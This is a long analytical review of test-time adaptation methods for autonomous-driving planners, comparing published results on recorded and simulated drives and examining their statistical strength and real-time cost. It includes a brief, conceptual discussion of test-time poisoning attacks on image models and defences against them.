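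Stabilisation also reduces temporary setbacks within a scene. On SparseDrive, L2 recovery in frames 21 to 25 was −27.5% without stabilisation and 25.8% with it. The unadapted model's error was 1.33 metres, which adaptation increased by about 5 centimetres without stabilisation and reduced by about 5 with it. By frames 31 to 35, recovery without stabilisation was back up to 32.5%, so the model had not collapsed.

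The safeguards can also slow useful adaptation. In frames 6 to 10, another planner, DistillDrive, recovered 31.5% of its lost accuracy without them and 24.2% with them. From frame 11 onwards, it recovered more with them.

### When the feedback is wrong

The rollback check relies on the same measured motion as the planning loss, so it can't detect an error in that measurement. Suppose the car moved 4.2 metres but faulty positioning reports 8.0. An update that lengthens the old plan from 5.0 to 5.1 metres lowers the measured loss from 9.0 to 8.4, so the method accepts it, even though the true loss rises from 0.64 to 0.81.

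This helps explain why UniAD's L2 recovery fell to about zero under heavy GPS and heading noise. With errors of 4 metres and 10 degrees, the collision rate still fell from 2.68% to 1.43%, but 1.43% is about five times the rate on clean data.

Constant errors could be worse than these random ones. Fang and colleagues drew the noise from a distribution centred on zero, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel over a scene. A wheel-speed sensor that reads 10% too high would turn 4.2 metres into 4.6 on every frame, and the updates would all push the plan in the same direction. Fang and colleagues did not test this kind of bias.

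A system could pause adaptation when its feedback seems unreliable, such as when its positioning reports high uncertainty or when GPS and wheel-speed measurements disagree. But pausing keeps the current weights, including any damage already done to them, so a late pause would also require a reset. A trigger based on the planner's indecision, like the one Jin and colleagues use in EvoPSF, can't replace these checks because indecision doesn't indicate whether the motion data are wrong. Fang and colleagues leave the question of when to pause and resume to future work.

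### Manipulated inputs

If a model doesn't adapt, a manipulated image can cause a wrong prediction only on that image. If the model adapts, the image can also cause an update that makes the model worse on the normal images that follow. Researchers call this *test-time poisoning*.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) reports that attacks caused large losses of accuracy in four adaptation methods, including Tent. Its experiments tested four defences: training on manipulated images in advance, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, and random resizing. Training on manipulated images could prevent the damage, but it lowered the model's ordinary performance and required more computation. The attacked models eventually recovered.

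*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) makes more realistic assumptions about attackers and again finds that manipulated images can lower accuracy on other people's normal images. The attacked methods included SAR and CoTTA, which have safeguards against accidental errors.

*MedBN* (2024) finds that earlier defences have limited effect and proposes one that developers can add to most adaptation methods. The defence recomputes normalisation statistics using the median instead of the mean. If four images give a channel values of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 and a manipulated one gives 12, the mean is 4.0 but the median is still 2.0. This protects the statistics as long as most inputs are normal, which is less certain when a car has only a few views of one street.

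None of the three studies appears to test an attack on a driving planner, and the results on CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C are for image classifiers. P²-TTA's rollback would reject a poisoned update that made the last plan fit the car's motion less well, but it could accept one that only weakened pedestrian detection. An attacker would have to alter the scene in front of the car or tamper with its camera feed, which is harder than sending images to an online service that adapts to everything its users submit.

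## Results on recorded drives

Three groups have tested adaptation on recorded nuScenes drives with corrupted images, all using the same planner, SparseDrive. *SparseDrive* (2024) describes a small and a larger version. The small one has a ResNet-50 image network and a position error of 0.61 metres on clean images. Jin and colleagues name this version, Yang and colleagues use the same image network and image size, and Fang and colleagues report a parameter count within 0.3% of the small version's. Despite the shared planner, adaptation more than halved the collision rate in some tests, barely changed it in others and raised it in several. Each group tested its own method but neither of the other two.

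### Degraded and missing images

Yang and colleagues adapted SparseDrive to eight corruptions at the highest severity. They write in the main text that CodeMerge trains only the 3D box head, but in the appendix they mention the detection and tracking heads. They don't say which parameters Tent changed, or whether they ever reset the model to its source weights. The collision rates in their table are averages over the planning horizons.

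| Corruption | Unadapted | Tent | MOS | CodeMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.215% | 0.090% | 0.134% | 0.110% |
| Colour quantisation | 0.159% | 0.120% | 0.118% | 0.125% |
| Low light | 0.276% | 0.123% | 0.136% | 0.117% |
| Excess brightness | 0.126% | 0.095% | 0.123% | 0.094% |
| Snow | 0.431% | 0.132% | 0.192% | 0.190% |
| Fog | 0.105% | 0.087% | 0.106% | 0.110% |
| *Mean, degraded images* | 0.219% | 0.108% | 0.135% | 0.124% |
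| Camera crash | 0.374% | 0.704% | 0.730% | 0.630% |
| Lost frames | 0.483% | 0.622% | 0.734% | 0.661% |
| *Mean, missing images* | 0.429% | 0.663% | 0.732% | 0.646% |

On degraded images, Tent and CodeMerge cut the number of colliding plans from about 13 to about 7 per time horizon, out of roughly 6,000. When images were missing, they raised it from 26 to about 40.

The two effects partly cancel in the average collision rate over all eight corruptions, which is 0.271% without adaptation, 0.247% with Tent and 0.255% with CodeMerge. This average depends on how common each fault is, and missing images make up a quarter of this benchmark. If they made up more than about 30%, Tent and CodeMerge would both have a higher average than the unadapted model. For MOS the threshold is 22%, so its average is already higher, at 0.284%.

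Tent, which Yang and colleagues include as a baseline for CodeMerge, has the lowest average collision rate overall. On degraded images, the two methods differ by only one colliding plan, which is too little to rank them. When Yang and colleagues varied how they chose and merged checkpoints, the collision rate under motion blur alone ranged from 0.095% to 0.149%, a difference of about three plans.

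The CodeMerge paper doesn't report planning scores on clean images, so a recovery rate can't be calculated from its results alone. Jin and colleagues measured a clean collision rate of 0.097% for the same planner. Relative to that rate, Tent eliminated about 91% of the collisions that the six image corruptions added, and CodeMerge eliminated 78%. Tent eliminated 40% of the added position error, and CodeMerge 54%. These are rough estimates, because the two groups may have scored their plans differently.

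### Detection scores and collisions

On the six degraded-image corruptions, Tent halved SparseDrive's collision rate but hardly changed its mean average precision (mAP), which went from 20.5% to 20.2%. The mismatch between mAP and collision rate is clearer on individual corruptions. Under colour quantisation, Tent lowered mAP from 20.2% to 14.2% and CodeMerge raised it to 27.4%, yet their collision rates were almost the same (0.120% and 0.125%), both below the unadapted model's 0.159%. In low light, the tracker found 17.0% of real objects after Tent's updates, down from 20.0%, but there were nine fewer colliding plans per horizon.

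With missing images, CodeMerge's small gains in mAP came with 68% more collisions for a camera crash and 37% more for lost frames.

Yang and colleagues tested three methods on eight corruptions and compared each result with the unadapted model. In eight of the 24 comparisons, mAP and the collision rate rose or fell together, so a developer who relied on mAP would have misjudged the effect on collisions. Three of those eight were in fog, where the number of colliding plans changed by about one at most.

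Worse forecasts of other road users may explain part of the problem with lost frames. End-to-end prediction accuracy (EPA) measures how many road users the model both detects and forecasts well, with a penalty for false detections. With lost frames, CodeMerge lowered SparseDrive's EPA from 0.183 to 0.095, so the planner had worse forecasts even though mAP had improved. But EPA rose slightly for the camera crash, where collisions increased the most. The lane map's precision fell there from 8.9% to 7.2%, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the extra collisions.

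### EvoPSF in rain, fog and snow

Jin and colleagues tested EvoPSF, which learns from errors in forecasts of other road users, on artificial rain, fog and snow. They compared it with updates that directly minimise the entropy of SparseDrive's planned paths. In their main text, they don't state how severe the corruptions were, which parameters either method updated, or a reset rule. Each cell gives the L2 error, then the collision rate.

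| Images | Unadapted | Planner entropy | EvoPSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.61 m, 0.097% | 0.64 m, 0.131% | 0.61 m, 0.090% |
| Rain | 0.79 m, 0.149% | 0.80 m, 0.156% | 0.79 m, 0.128% |
| Fog | 1.61 m, 0.763% | 1.65 m, 0.820% | 1.60 m, 0.749% |
| Snow | 1.62 m, 1.084% | 1.74 m, 1.139% | 1.61 m, 1.070% |

EvoPSF lowered the collision rate in every row, but only by about one colliding plan per horizon in each kind of weather. Jin and colleagues report an average reduction of 5.74%. Most of that comes from rain, the mildest of the three conditions, where the rate fell by 14.1%, compared with 1.8% in fog and 1.3% in snow. The corresponding recovery rates are 40% in rain, 2% in fog and 1% in snow. EvoPSF's confidence filter may partly explain the difference, but the paper doesn't say how many training targets the filter kept in each condition.

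Minimising the planner's entropy added about three colliding plans per horizon in fog and in snow, more than EvoPSF removed. It also added about two per horizon on clean images.

### Six planners with P²-TTA

Fang and colleagues adapted the learned scales and shifts of selected normalisation layers and reset them after each scene. The table gives their results for severity-5 Gaussian noise, starting with the planner whose collision rate fell the most. Each row lists the score on clean images, then on noisy images without adaptation, then on noisy images with adaptation. SparseDrive's errors look larger because only its row uses endpoint scoring.

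| Planner | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Collision recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28, 5.29, 4.60 | 1.61, 5.13, 4.03 | 31.3% |
| SparseDrive | 1.13, 1.50, 1.40 | 0.30, 1.30, 0.85 | 45.5% |
| UniAD | 0.94, 1.38, 1.25 | 0.29, 0.95, 0.72 | 34.8% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.08, 0.29, 0.23 | 28.6% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58, 0.80, 0.76 | 0.07, 0.31, 0.28 | 12.5% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63, 0.65, 0.63 | 0.18, 0.25, 0.23 | 27.3% |

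Both errors fell for every planner, and the mean collision recovery was 30.0%. The number of collisions avoided varied much more between planners than the recovery rate did. ST-P3 produced about 66 fewer colliding plans per horizon and UniAD 14 fewer, while DistillDrive, DiffusionDrive and CoIRL-AD each produced between one and four fewer.

The mean recovery rates for the other image corruptions were:

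| Corruption | L2 recovery | Collision recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Excess brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

L2 recovery in fog is high partly because fog had added only a few centimetres of error to most planners, which makes the denominators small. Only ST-P3 had noticeably fewer collisions in fog after adaptation, with its rate falling from 5.38% to 3.15%. The other five rates changed by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is less than one plan. There was more to recover in snow, where UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.97% to 0.84% and CoIRL-AD's from 0.53% to 0.46%, but SparseDrive's fell only from 0.49% to 0.48%. With excess brightness, the clearest gain apart from ST-P3's was DiffusionDrive's, whose collision rate fell from 0.20% to 0.13%, or by about four plans.

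Fang and colleagues also tested the six planners on motion blur combined with errors in the car's measured position and heading. Mean collision recovery was 30.4%, but the median was about 15%. The mean was higher because UniAD recovered 97.4%, with its collision rate falling from 1.30% to 0.32%. UniAD receives the faulty motion data as an input, and P²-TTA adapts the layers that process it. The updates may have reduced the influence of that input without making the model better at processing blurred images. Fang and colleagues did not test blur and motion errors separately, so this explanation is untested.

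### Plans that got worse

Adaptation lowered collision rates more consistently in the far part of the planned path than in the near part, a difference the averages don't show. For Gaussian noise, fog, snow and brightness, Fang and colleagues report collision rates with and without adaptation for each planner and corruption, giving 24 pairs at each time horizon. At 3 seconds, adaptation lowered the rate in 19 pairs and raised it in one. At 1 second, it lowered the rate in nine, left it unchanged in eight and raised it in seven.

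Most of the increases at 1 second amount to one or two plans. The exceptions are UniAD in snow, where the collision rate rose from 0.38% to 0.48% (six plans), and ST-P3 in fog, where it rose from 0.38% to 0.64% (about 16 plans). Collisions this early are rare, so the counts are noisy. But early collisions matter more than later ones, because a car that replans every half-second drives only the first half-second of each path and has several chances to correct the rest.

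Position error also rose in some individual scenarios under severe noise, though Fang and colleagues don't say how many. In one of the failures they illustrate, from a run with non-default settings, the adapted path overshoots the recorded path and ends up on the opposite side.

### Clean images, changing contrast and new cities

P²-TTA did no measurable harm on clean images. ST-P3's position error fell from 3.28 to 3.14 metres, while the errors of UniAD, DistillDrive and DiffusionDrive changed by a centimetre or less. Their collision rates stayed within 0.02 percentage points of their rates without adaptation. Because the models reset after every scene, these results are weak evidence of how P²-TTA would perform on a long drive in good weather.

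When contrast worsened over 10 frames and improved over the next 10, adaptation lowered position error by 9.6% and collision rate by 15.5%, averaged across five planners. ST-P3's collision rate again fell the most, from 4.94% to 2.88%. The other four planners' collision rates fell by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points each, an average relative reduction of about 9%. Fang and colleagues don't score the two halves separately, so it is unclear whether the adapted models coped with the return to normal contrast.

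The published contrast results may also contain an error. DistillDrive and DiffusionDrive have identical collision rates at every horizon, before and after adaptation. Two different planners are very unlikely to produce identical results by chance, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

The only tests of a shift without artificial corruption involve a change of city. When Fang and colleagues moved SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore, P²-TTA lowered the collision rate in all three parts of the city that they tested:

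- from 0.51% to 0.47% in Holland Village
- from 0.45% to 0.25% in One-North
- from 0.10% to 0.06% in Queenstown

It also reduced position error by 7 to 16 centimetres. Jin and colleagues tested the same transfer, and EvoPSF lowered the collision rate from 0.38% to 0.34% and position error by 2 centimetres. These gains are encouraging because the shift was not simulated. However, a new city also changes the road layout and the side of the road people drive on, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the methods handle poor visibility.

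Fang and colleagues report a much larger gain for scenes in which road users interact closely. Averaged over four corruptions, the collision rate halved from 0.80% to 0.40%. But these scenes make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, or at most about 300 frames, so a rate of 0.80% corresponds to two or three colliding plans per horizon. Without adaptation, the same planner collided less often in fog (0.51%) than on clean images (1.15%), which suggests chance has a large effect on these figures.

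### Why the results for entropy differ

Snow is useful for comparing the studies because all three groups tested SparseDrive in it. Yang and colleagues' unadapted scores were also similar to those of Fang and colleagues.

| Method | Parameters updated | Reset | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent (Yang and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | 0.89 to 0.76 m | 0.431% to 0.132% |
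| CodeMerge (Yang and colleagues) | 3D box head | Not stated | 0.89 to 0.76 m | 0.431% to 0.190% |
| P²-TTA (Fang and colleagues) | Normalisation scales and shifts | Every scene | 0.85 to 0.80 m | 0.49% to 0.48% |
| Planner entropy (Jin and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | 1.62 to 1.74 m | 1.084% to 1.139% |
| EvoPSF (Jin and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | 1.62 to 1.61 m | 1.084% to 1.070% |

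The most obvious difference is where the method measures entropy. Tent normally minimises the entropy of a model's class predictions, which for SparseDrive would be its detection scores. Jin and colleagues instead minimise the entropy of the planned paths. When Fang and colleagues used detection entropy alone on SparseDrive under Gaussian noise, it removed 18.2% of the collisions that the noise had added. Minimising detection entropy therefore reduced this planner's collisions on degraded images in two studies, while minimising the entropy of its planned paths increased them in a third. But no group compared the two signals with the same parameters and images, and the gains differed greatly between the two groups that used detection entropy.

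Detection entropy might reduce collisions by suppressing false boxes, so that the planner no longer swerves around objects that aren't there. This would also lower the detector's confidence in real objects, which fits the drop in mAP in four of the six degraded-image corruptions. However, suppressing boxes can't be the whole explanation, because Tent also suppressed detections when images were missing, and collisions went up.

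Which parameters a method adapts may matter more than its loss. In its standard form, Tent recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics of the image network, and CodeMerge's unexplained improvement in lane mapping suggests that its statistics changed too. P²-TTA adapts layers in SparseDrive's detection-classification branches and planner but does not change the image network, so it has to work with features that snow has already distorted.

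Tent, MOS and CodeMerge train on different signals, yet all three helped with degraded images and increased collisions with missing ones. Changed statistics could also explain this pattern. Snow affects all six cameras similarly, so statistics pooled across them suit every view. A black image distorts the pooled statistics for the cameras that still work. For example, if a channel normally has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and one camera goes black and contributes only zeros, the pooled mean drops to 1.67 and the standard deviation rises to 1.18. After normalization, the values in the five working views have 15% less contrast and average 0.28 instead of 0. With three cameras black, the average rises to 0.82.

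This explanation is untested, and it doesn't account for CodeMerge's higher mAP on missing images. If new statistics alone lowered collisions in snow and raised them after a camera crash, they would explain the pattern without entropy or pseudo-labels.

The methods also differ greatly in *how far the parameters move*. Yang and colleagues train with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0000001. A typical step changes a weight by no more than about that amount, so even 6,000 updates in the same direction would move it by only about 0.0006. P²-TTA can move a scale or shift by more than that in a single frame. Such small updates make it less likely that CodeMerge's whole gain came from its trained weights, although small changes to many weights can add up. Jin and colleagues also use a small learning rate, 0.0000003, yet EvoPSF ruined detection when they removed its confidence filter.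 Yang and colleagues don't state the learning rate they used for Tent.

The last difference is *how long the model adapts*. P²-TTA resets after about 40 frames, and on SparseDrive it recovered none of the lost position accuracy in the first five. If Yang and colleagues never reset their models, Tent and CodeMerge could build up corrections over thousands of frames with the same kind of snow, and would start slowly only once. That would favour them in this benchmark, where the corruption never changes during a run. Running P²-TTA without resets, or Tent with a reset after every scene, would show how much of the gap comes from resetting.

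## Results in simulated driving

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive simulate a car following the planned path, which nuScenes does not. Fang and colleagues tested P²-TTA in both simulators under severe Gaussian noise. In NAVSIM, all seven planners improved, but together they regained only about 5% of the points they had lost to the noise. In Bench2Drive, where the model steers for the whole route, collisions occurred in 33 of 50 runs without adaptation and 28 of 50 with it.

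### When the car follows its own plan

Suppose noise makes a model drift 10 centimetres to the left every half-second. In a recording, the next frame puts the car back on the human driver's path, so the errors don't add up. When the model steers the car in simulation, they accumulate, and after five seconds the car is a metre from the centre of its lane. Its cameras then show the road from a position that was rare in training, which may cause further errors. A better planner would steer back towards the centre, and if it corrected half of the offset at each step, the car would settle 20 centimetres away.

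A closed-loop test measures both how often a model makes mistakes and how well it recovers from them. Tests on recorded drives can be a poor guide to closed-loop performance. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that, on Bench2Drive, the planner TCP-traj had more than twice UniAD's position error (1.70 metres against 0.73) but a higher driving score (59.90 against 45.81).

Adaptation makes the loop more complicated because each update changes how the car moves, and therefore the images and observed motion that P²-TTA uses for its next update.

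Results also depend on whether other road users react to the test car. If the test car brakes for a vehicle that isn't there, a van behind it that replays recorded movements will hit it, whereas a reactive van will brake too. Reactive traffic can also hide mistakes, because other drivers may make room for a car that cuts in badly.

| Test | Later images depend on the car's actions | Other vehicles react |
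|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | No | No |
| NAVSIM | No later images | No |
| NAVSIM v2 | Approximately | Yes |
| DriveE2E | Yes | No |
| HUGSIM | Yes | Yes |
| Bench2Drive | Yes | Yes |

*DriveE2E* (2025) places 800 recorded traffic scenarios in the CARLA simulator, where the model drives one car and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) runs its closed-loop tests in HUGSIM, which reconstructs 3D scenes from real photographs and includes other vehicles that respond to the model's car.

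### Where NAVSIM fits

NAVSIM simulates each plan for four seconds. A controller computes the steering and acceleration ten times a second, so the car may not follow an abrupt plan exactly. *NAVSIM* calls this a middle ground between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives no new images during this time, so the test doesn't model compounding errors, as *BLUE* (2026) also notes.

NAVSIM's test set, navtest, filters out most of the easy driving that dominates nuScenes. A car that keeps its speed and heading scores 22 out of 100 on the filtered scenes, compared with 79 on the unfiltered data. It is therefore harder for a planner to score well without using its cameras, although a small network given only the car's motion and a navigation command still scores 66.4.

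A later version, NAVSIM v2, adds an approximate test of recovery. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, rendered views in advance from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path, and at various distances along it. The planner makes a second plan from each view. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by a weighted average of the second plans' scores, with the most weight given to the views closest to where the first plan ended.

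The two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results among 83 planners, compared with 70% for a single stage. But these planners received the true positions of other road users and an accurate map, so the comparison doesn't cover errors caused by bad images. Cao and colleagues also removed scenes in which water droplets or lens flare had seriously affected the cameras, although a test of adaptation should include real faults like these.

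### P²-TTA on NAVSIM

Fang and colleagues used the original, single-stage NAVSIM and added severity-5 Gaussian noise to the camera images. The table gives each planner's PDMS, the combined score for safety, progress and comfort.

| Planner | Clean | Noisy | Adapted | Points lost | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 88.8 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MeanFuser | 89.0 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
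| WoTE | 89.9 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.0 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| DriveLaW | 89.0 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 9.9 | 0.7 |
| GoalFlow | 91.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

DiffusionDrive gained the most from adaptation. Noise lowered its collision subscore from 99.2 to 90.4, and adaptation raised it to 91.2. If the test used all 12,146 navtest scenes, and counting each collision with a static object as half, the noise caused the equivalent of about 1,070 additional collisions with other road users, and adaptation prevented about 100 of them. Noise also lowered the subscore for near misses from 94.8 to 80.0, and adaptation raised it to 81.2.

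Adaptation increased the progress subscore for six of the seven planners and left DriveVLA-W0's unchanged, so the gains didn't come from more timid driving. No safety subscore fell for any planner. Every planner improved in a test of thousands of scenes, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. LTF, which uses only cameras and lost the most, recovered less than 2% of its loss.

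The gains are small partly because each sample allows only one update, and P²-TTA's default cap limits that update to a change of 0.005 in any scale or shift. On nuScenes, UniAD needed about 30 frames to reach its highest recovery, so the NAVSIM results may understate what P²-TTA could achieve over a longer drive.

### Centaur on uncorrupted images

Centaur, which makes a planner more decisive about its direction, produced larger gains on NAVSIM. In single runs on navtest, Sima and colleagues used it to raise Hydra-MDP's PDMS from 90.3 to 92.6, closing about half of the gap to human drivers, who score 94.8. The near-miss subscore rose from 93.9 to 98.0 and the collision subscore from 98.4 to 99.5, while progress fell slightly, from 86.5 to 85.9. A related method raised TransFuser's PDMS from 83.4 to 85.7. It groups candidate paths by their distance from TransFuser's predicted path and from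 samples of its predicted distribution.

On the official leaderboard, Centaur averaged 92.1 over three training runs. The earlier Hydra-MDP entry, which combined three models, scored 91.3.

Sima and colleagues tested Centaur on uncorrupted images, so its gains don't measure how much a planner recovers when cameras fail. Centaur's 2.3-point gain also isn't comparable to P²-TTA's gains of 0.2 to 0.8, because the planners, inputs and number of past frames differ.

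Centaur comes closest to testing poor visibility with navsafe, a set of 229 difficult navtest frames that Sima and colleagues divided into ten categories. The "Bad weather" category contains 39 frames of real driving, and the table gives the PDMS for it.

| Planner | Bad weather |
|---|---|
| Car's motion and navigation command only | 33.4 |
| Hydra-MDP | 35.7 |
| TransFuser | 55.2 |
| Centaur | 60.2 |
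| LTF | 62.8 |
| Hydra-MDP with paths grouped by subscore | 64.4 |
| Human driver | 90.7 |

Centaur's gain of 24.5 points over Hydra-MDP equals about ten of the 39 frames going from a score of 0 to a perfect score. But the way the frames were chosen probably exaggerates this gain. To build navsafe, Sima and colleagues sorted the navtest clips by Hydra-MDP's performance, and human annotators then looked for likely failures. If this favoured clips on which Hydra-MDP had done badly partly by chance, almost any change to the planner would have raised the score.

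LTF's result supports this explanation. LTF uses only cameras and didn't adapt, yet it scored higher than Centaur in bad weather, so the weather alone can't explain Hydra-MDP's very low score. Sima and colleagues don't separate rain from fog or say how badly the weather degraded the images.

Across all of navsafe, the reported score rises from 56.5 with Hydra-MDP to 74.1 with Centaur. These overall scores don't match the category scores, which average 49.4 and 68.9 when weighted by the number of frames. The gain is large either way, but Centaur scored lower than Hydra-MDP, 59.3 to 71.6, in the 11 frames that required the car to yield, for example to pedestrians.

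### P²-TTA on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is the only one of these tests that combines corrupted images, adaptation and a model that steers continuously. Fang and colleagues ran five models on the same ten routes, again with severity-5 Gaussian noise. Each cell lists the result on clean images, then on noisy images without adaptation, then on noisy images with adaptation.

| Model | Driving score | Routes with a collision | Successful routes |
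|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3, 38.7, 43.7 | 5, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 3 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6, 52.1, 56.0 | 6, 7, 6 | 2, 2, 3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6, 40.6, 45.3 | 2, 8, 8 | 6, 1, 1 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4, 50.0, 59.3 | 3, 7, 4 | 4, 2, 2 |
| SimLingo | 89.0, 68.6, 74.2 | 2, 4, 3 | 7, 4, 6 |
| *All five* | 71.0, 50.0, 55.7 (mean) | 18, 33, 28 (total) | 22, 12, 15 (total) |

Noise increased the number of runs with a collision by 15, and adaptation reduced it by five. Adaptation also recovered 27% of the average driving score lost to noise. It raised the driving score of all five models but reduced collisions for only three, and TransFuser++ accounts for three of the five avoided collisions.

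The noise degraded SparseDriveV2's driving the most. After adaptation, its driving score rose by 4.7 points, but it still collided on eight of ten routes and its number of successful routes did not change. The score may have risen because the model drove further before getting stuck or committed fewer violations on the same routes.

Avoiding a collision didn't always lead to a successful drive. Five of the noisy runs and seven of the adapted runs failed without a collision. TransFuser++ had three fewer collisions after adaptation but no more successful routes. The cars that failed without colliding might have run out of time, left the road or ignored a red light, but Fang and colleagues don't report which. They also don't give Bench2Drive's separate measure of speed, so slower driving could explain part of the improvement.

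P²-TTA's motion loss should provide little correction when the model itself is steering. The higher driving scores suggest that adaptation can help anyway, perhaps through the entropy loss. But Fang and colleagues didn't test the two losses separately in Bench2Drive, and they don't say which layers they adapted in these five models or when they reset them.

Three individual drives also compare adapted and unadapted models. In one, noise leads UniAD to sideswipe a vehicle that cuts in, while the adapted model completes the route. In another, an adapted model slows earlier for a pedestrian, and in the third, an adapted model stays on a road that the unadapted model leaves. These drives show what an improvement could look like, but not how often it happens.

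### How strong the collision result is

A sign test gives a rough idea of whether the drop from 33 to 28 could be chance. It considers only the runs whose outcome changed and asks how often a fair coin would produce such a one-sided split. In the most favourable case, adaptation prevented five collisions and caused none. The two-sided probability is then

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

which is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. If adaptation instead prevented eight collisions and caused three, the net change would be the same, but p would be 0.23. The published totals don't reveal how many outcomes changed in each direction.

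Even the p-value of 0.06 is too low, because the test assumes that the 50 runs are independent, but all five models drove the same ten routes. If adaptation helps at one difficult junction, it may help several models there, and the test would count these related improvements as independent evidence.

The choice of configuration introduces another bias, because when several were available, Fang and colleagues reported the one with the highest driving score after adaptation. If adaptation had no effect but the score varied between configurations with a standard deviation of 3 points, picking the best of three would produce an apparent gain of about 2.5 points on average. The reported gains range from 3.9 to 9.3 points, so a bias of this size wouldn't explain all of them, but the paper gives neither the number of configurations nor the variation between them. Since collisions lower the driving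 score, the selection also favours low collision counts.

The number of runs per route is also unclear. Fang and colleagues say that all their results are averages over three runs, but the Bench2Drive results look like single runs. All 30 collision and success percentages there are multiples of 10, whereas averaging three runs over ten routes could also give values such as 63.3% or 66.7%.

The evidence that adaptation reduces collisions is therefore suggestive at best, since the results are consistent with either a useful reduction or none. The harm from the noise is much clearer, since it nearly doubled the number of runs with a collision.

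A larger test would be practical. If adaptation prevented a collision on 15% of routes and caused one on 5%, about 155 independent routes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference for a single model, and Bench2Drive's full set has 220. The test should fix the configuration beforehand and include adapted runs on clean images, which are missing from the ten-route results.

### Other closed-loop tests

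A limited search found no other closed-loop test of adaptation to corrupted camera images, and none in a real vehicle. The closed-loop evidence is therefore limited to one method, one kind of noise and ten simulated routes, with no tests on fog, snow, blur or missing images.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests a driving model in CARLA with a corrupted camera, a corrupted lidar or both, and keeps the fault in place for the entire route. The model learns during training to rely less on a faulty sensor, and the study doesn't describe any updates to the model during the drive. The same set-up would suit a test of continual adaptation, because a persistent fault gives an adapting model time to improve or gradually get worse.

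*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) adjusts released driving models to real vehicles before testing them in a simulator that generates the camera images. The model replans about every half-second, while the other road users follow their recorded paths. When the study compared pairs of models on individual events, a score based on simulating the plan usually favoured the model that did better in the closed-loop tests, but a score based on the planned trajectory did not. This gives some reason to take P²-TTA's small NAVSIM gains more seriously than its reductions in L2 error, although the study used neither corrupted images nor test-time adaptation.

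## Deciding whether to adapt in a vehicle

Bench2Drive pauses its simulated world while the model computes, so P²-TTA's scores there include no penalty for the time adaptation takes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the benchmark for this in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*. A real car keeps moving while the model computes, and at 60 kilometres per hour it covers 1.7 metres every tenth of a second. An update that improves the plan can still make the driving worse if the plan arrives late.

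### The time budget at 10 hertz

Fang and colleagues timed P²-TTA on A800 GPUs, which are built for data centres. Its updates took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame across six planners, ranging from 8.0 for CoIRL-AD to 47.2 for UniAD. A driving system that runs at 10 hertz has 100 milliseconds for each frame. If planning takes 70 milliseconds, an average update brings the total to 89.9, which is within the limit, but an update as slow as UniAD's brings it to 117.2, which exceeds it.

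Most published planners use the whole time budget before they adapt. The planning times below come from *UniTeD* (2026), and *Bridging Past and Future* gives the same figure for UniAD. The times were measured on different GPUs, so the totals are approximate.

| Planner | Planning | Adaptation (standard deviation) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 555.6 ms | 47.2 ms (18.3) | 602.8 ms |
| DiffusionDrive | 122.0 ms | 16.4 ms (18.4) | 138.4 ms |
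| SparseDrive | 111.1 ms | 17.7 ms (8.5) | 128.8 ms |

Average times also don't show how long the slowest frames take, which matters most for meeting a deadline. DiffusionDrive's adaptation time has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so some updates must take several times longer than average. Ji and colleagues found a similar long tail in UniAD's planning time.

The reported adaptation time for UniAD looks surprisingly short. It is less than a tenth of one ordinary UniAD pass, even though P²-TTA has to calculate a gradient and run the previous frame through the model again to check the new parameters. Reusing stored image features could save some of this work, because P²-TTA doesn't change the image network. But it does adapt UniAD's perception transformer, so everything from there to the planner would have to run again. Fang and colleagues don't break the time down, so developers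 should measure a complete update themselves.

### Updating after the plan

Running the update before planning delays every plan by the time the update takes. UniAD's update takes 47.2 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels 0.8 metres. If the 70-millisecond planner issues its plan first and updates afterwards, the plan is on time but uses weights adapted only to earlier frames. This one-frame delay makes little difference in steady fog.

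However, changing the order doesn't shorten the computation. A 47.2-millisecond update would still finish 17 milliseconds after the next frame arrives, and the delay would grow until the system skipped a frame. Updating on every second frame would stop the delay from growing, since two plans and one update take 187 of the available 200 milliseconds, but every second plan would be 17 milliseconds late. A second processor could also run the updates, as Centaur's design allows, but it would need its own copy of the model and would have to transfer new weights between frames.

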